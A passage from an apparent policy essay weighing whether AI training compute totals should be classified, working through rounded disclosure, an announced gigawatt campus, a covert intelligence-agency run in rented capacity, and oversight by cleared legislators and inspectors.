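A developer could round its total to the nearest half power of ten, such as 10²⁶, 3 × 10²⁶ or 10²⁷. The published number would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true one. At the recent growth rate, compute would increase about 80-fold over three years, and rounding the starting and ending totals could make that increase look like anything from 25-fold to 250-fold. Rounded totals would be imprecise, but far better than present estimates.

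A rival could still budget for a training run from a rounded compute figure. With only that figure, the state with 20,000 chips that needed 169 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP would expect to need between 95 and 300 days. The rounded figure would be less useful for checking a stolen recipe or working out the developer's ratio of data to parameters.

Officials could classify everything about models the government commissions and leave commercial models alone. This needs no new law, because the government can already classify work it pays for. But Kokotajlo's objection is strongest here, since a secret government project could have even fewer outside critics than a secret commercial one. A company might also seek a small government contract in order to conceal its work. Kokotajlo similarly predicts that the leaders of a secret AGI project would bring in the president as protection against whistleblowers.

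### An announced gigawatt campus

Suppose a company announces a 1,000 MW campus and says it will train its next model there. Classifying the address would achieve nothing, because residents have seen the plans and satellites can follow the construction. But the company has strong reason to keep secret the details of how to disable the cooling or the power supply, especially if an attack could cost less than $20,000.

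Anyone can calculate that the site could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The highest estimate in Our World in Data's collection is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the site could perform that many in four weeks. But outsiders don't know how much of its capacity goes to training, experiments or customers.

The company could report the exact training total to the government when the run ends, publish a rounded figure when it releases the model, and publish the exact figure a year later. A rival would learn the run's approximate size only after it was too late to interfere. The weights and the newest methods would remain secret. The rounded figure might also reassure a rival that had feared a larger run.

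Making the total a state secret would hide the exact figure for about a year, but not the rounded one. This is a small gain for a law that would restrict what private companies may say about their own products.

### A covert run in rented capacity

Now suppose an intelligence agency secretly rents a tenth of the same campus, or 100 MW. It could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. The agency might use its model to search for weaknesses in a rival's communications, and the rival would change its systems if it learned of the project.

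The case for secrecy is strong here for nearly every detail. The agency's purpose is clearly a matter of national security, and outsiders cannot easily discover it. Publishing even a rounded compute figure would do harm by revealing that the project exists. The building's address is already public, but the agency's presence there is not.

Renting computing capacity is a good way to hide a training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows that much of the world's AI computing capacity belongs to users other than frontier labs, so a large customer without a famous name would attract little attention. The provider's engineers and accountants would still know that someone was renting the capacity.

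The government can keep its own project secret even if the other tenants on the campus publish their figures. An analyst could subtract those figures from the campus's capacity and look for unexplained use, but this would have the same weakness as the CIA's subtraction in the Urals. Epoch's estimate of a 1,000 MW site might easily be wrong by several hundred megawatts, and the agency uses only 100. If the other tenants published rounded totals after their runs had finished, the analyst could not distinguish the agency's share from the errors.

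Kokotajlo's objection still applies to the agency. If its model turned out to be dangerous, or if officials used it against their domestic opponents, the public would have no chance to object. Groves hid the Manhattan Project from Congress, though Soviet spies knew it well. An agency could avoid repeating that by reporting the run's size, purpose and safety tests to cleared members of Congress and to inspectors outside its own chain of command, and by setting a declassification date before the run begins. Each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, but a few dozen legislators and inspectors would add little risk if hundreds of engineers and contractors already knew about the project.
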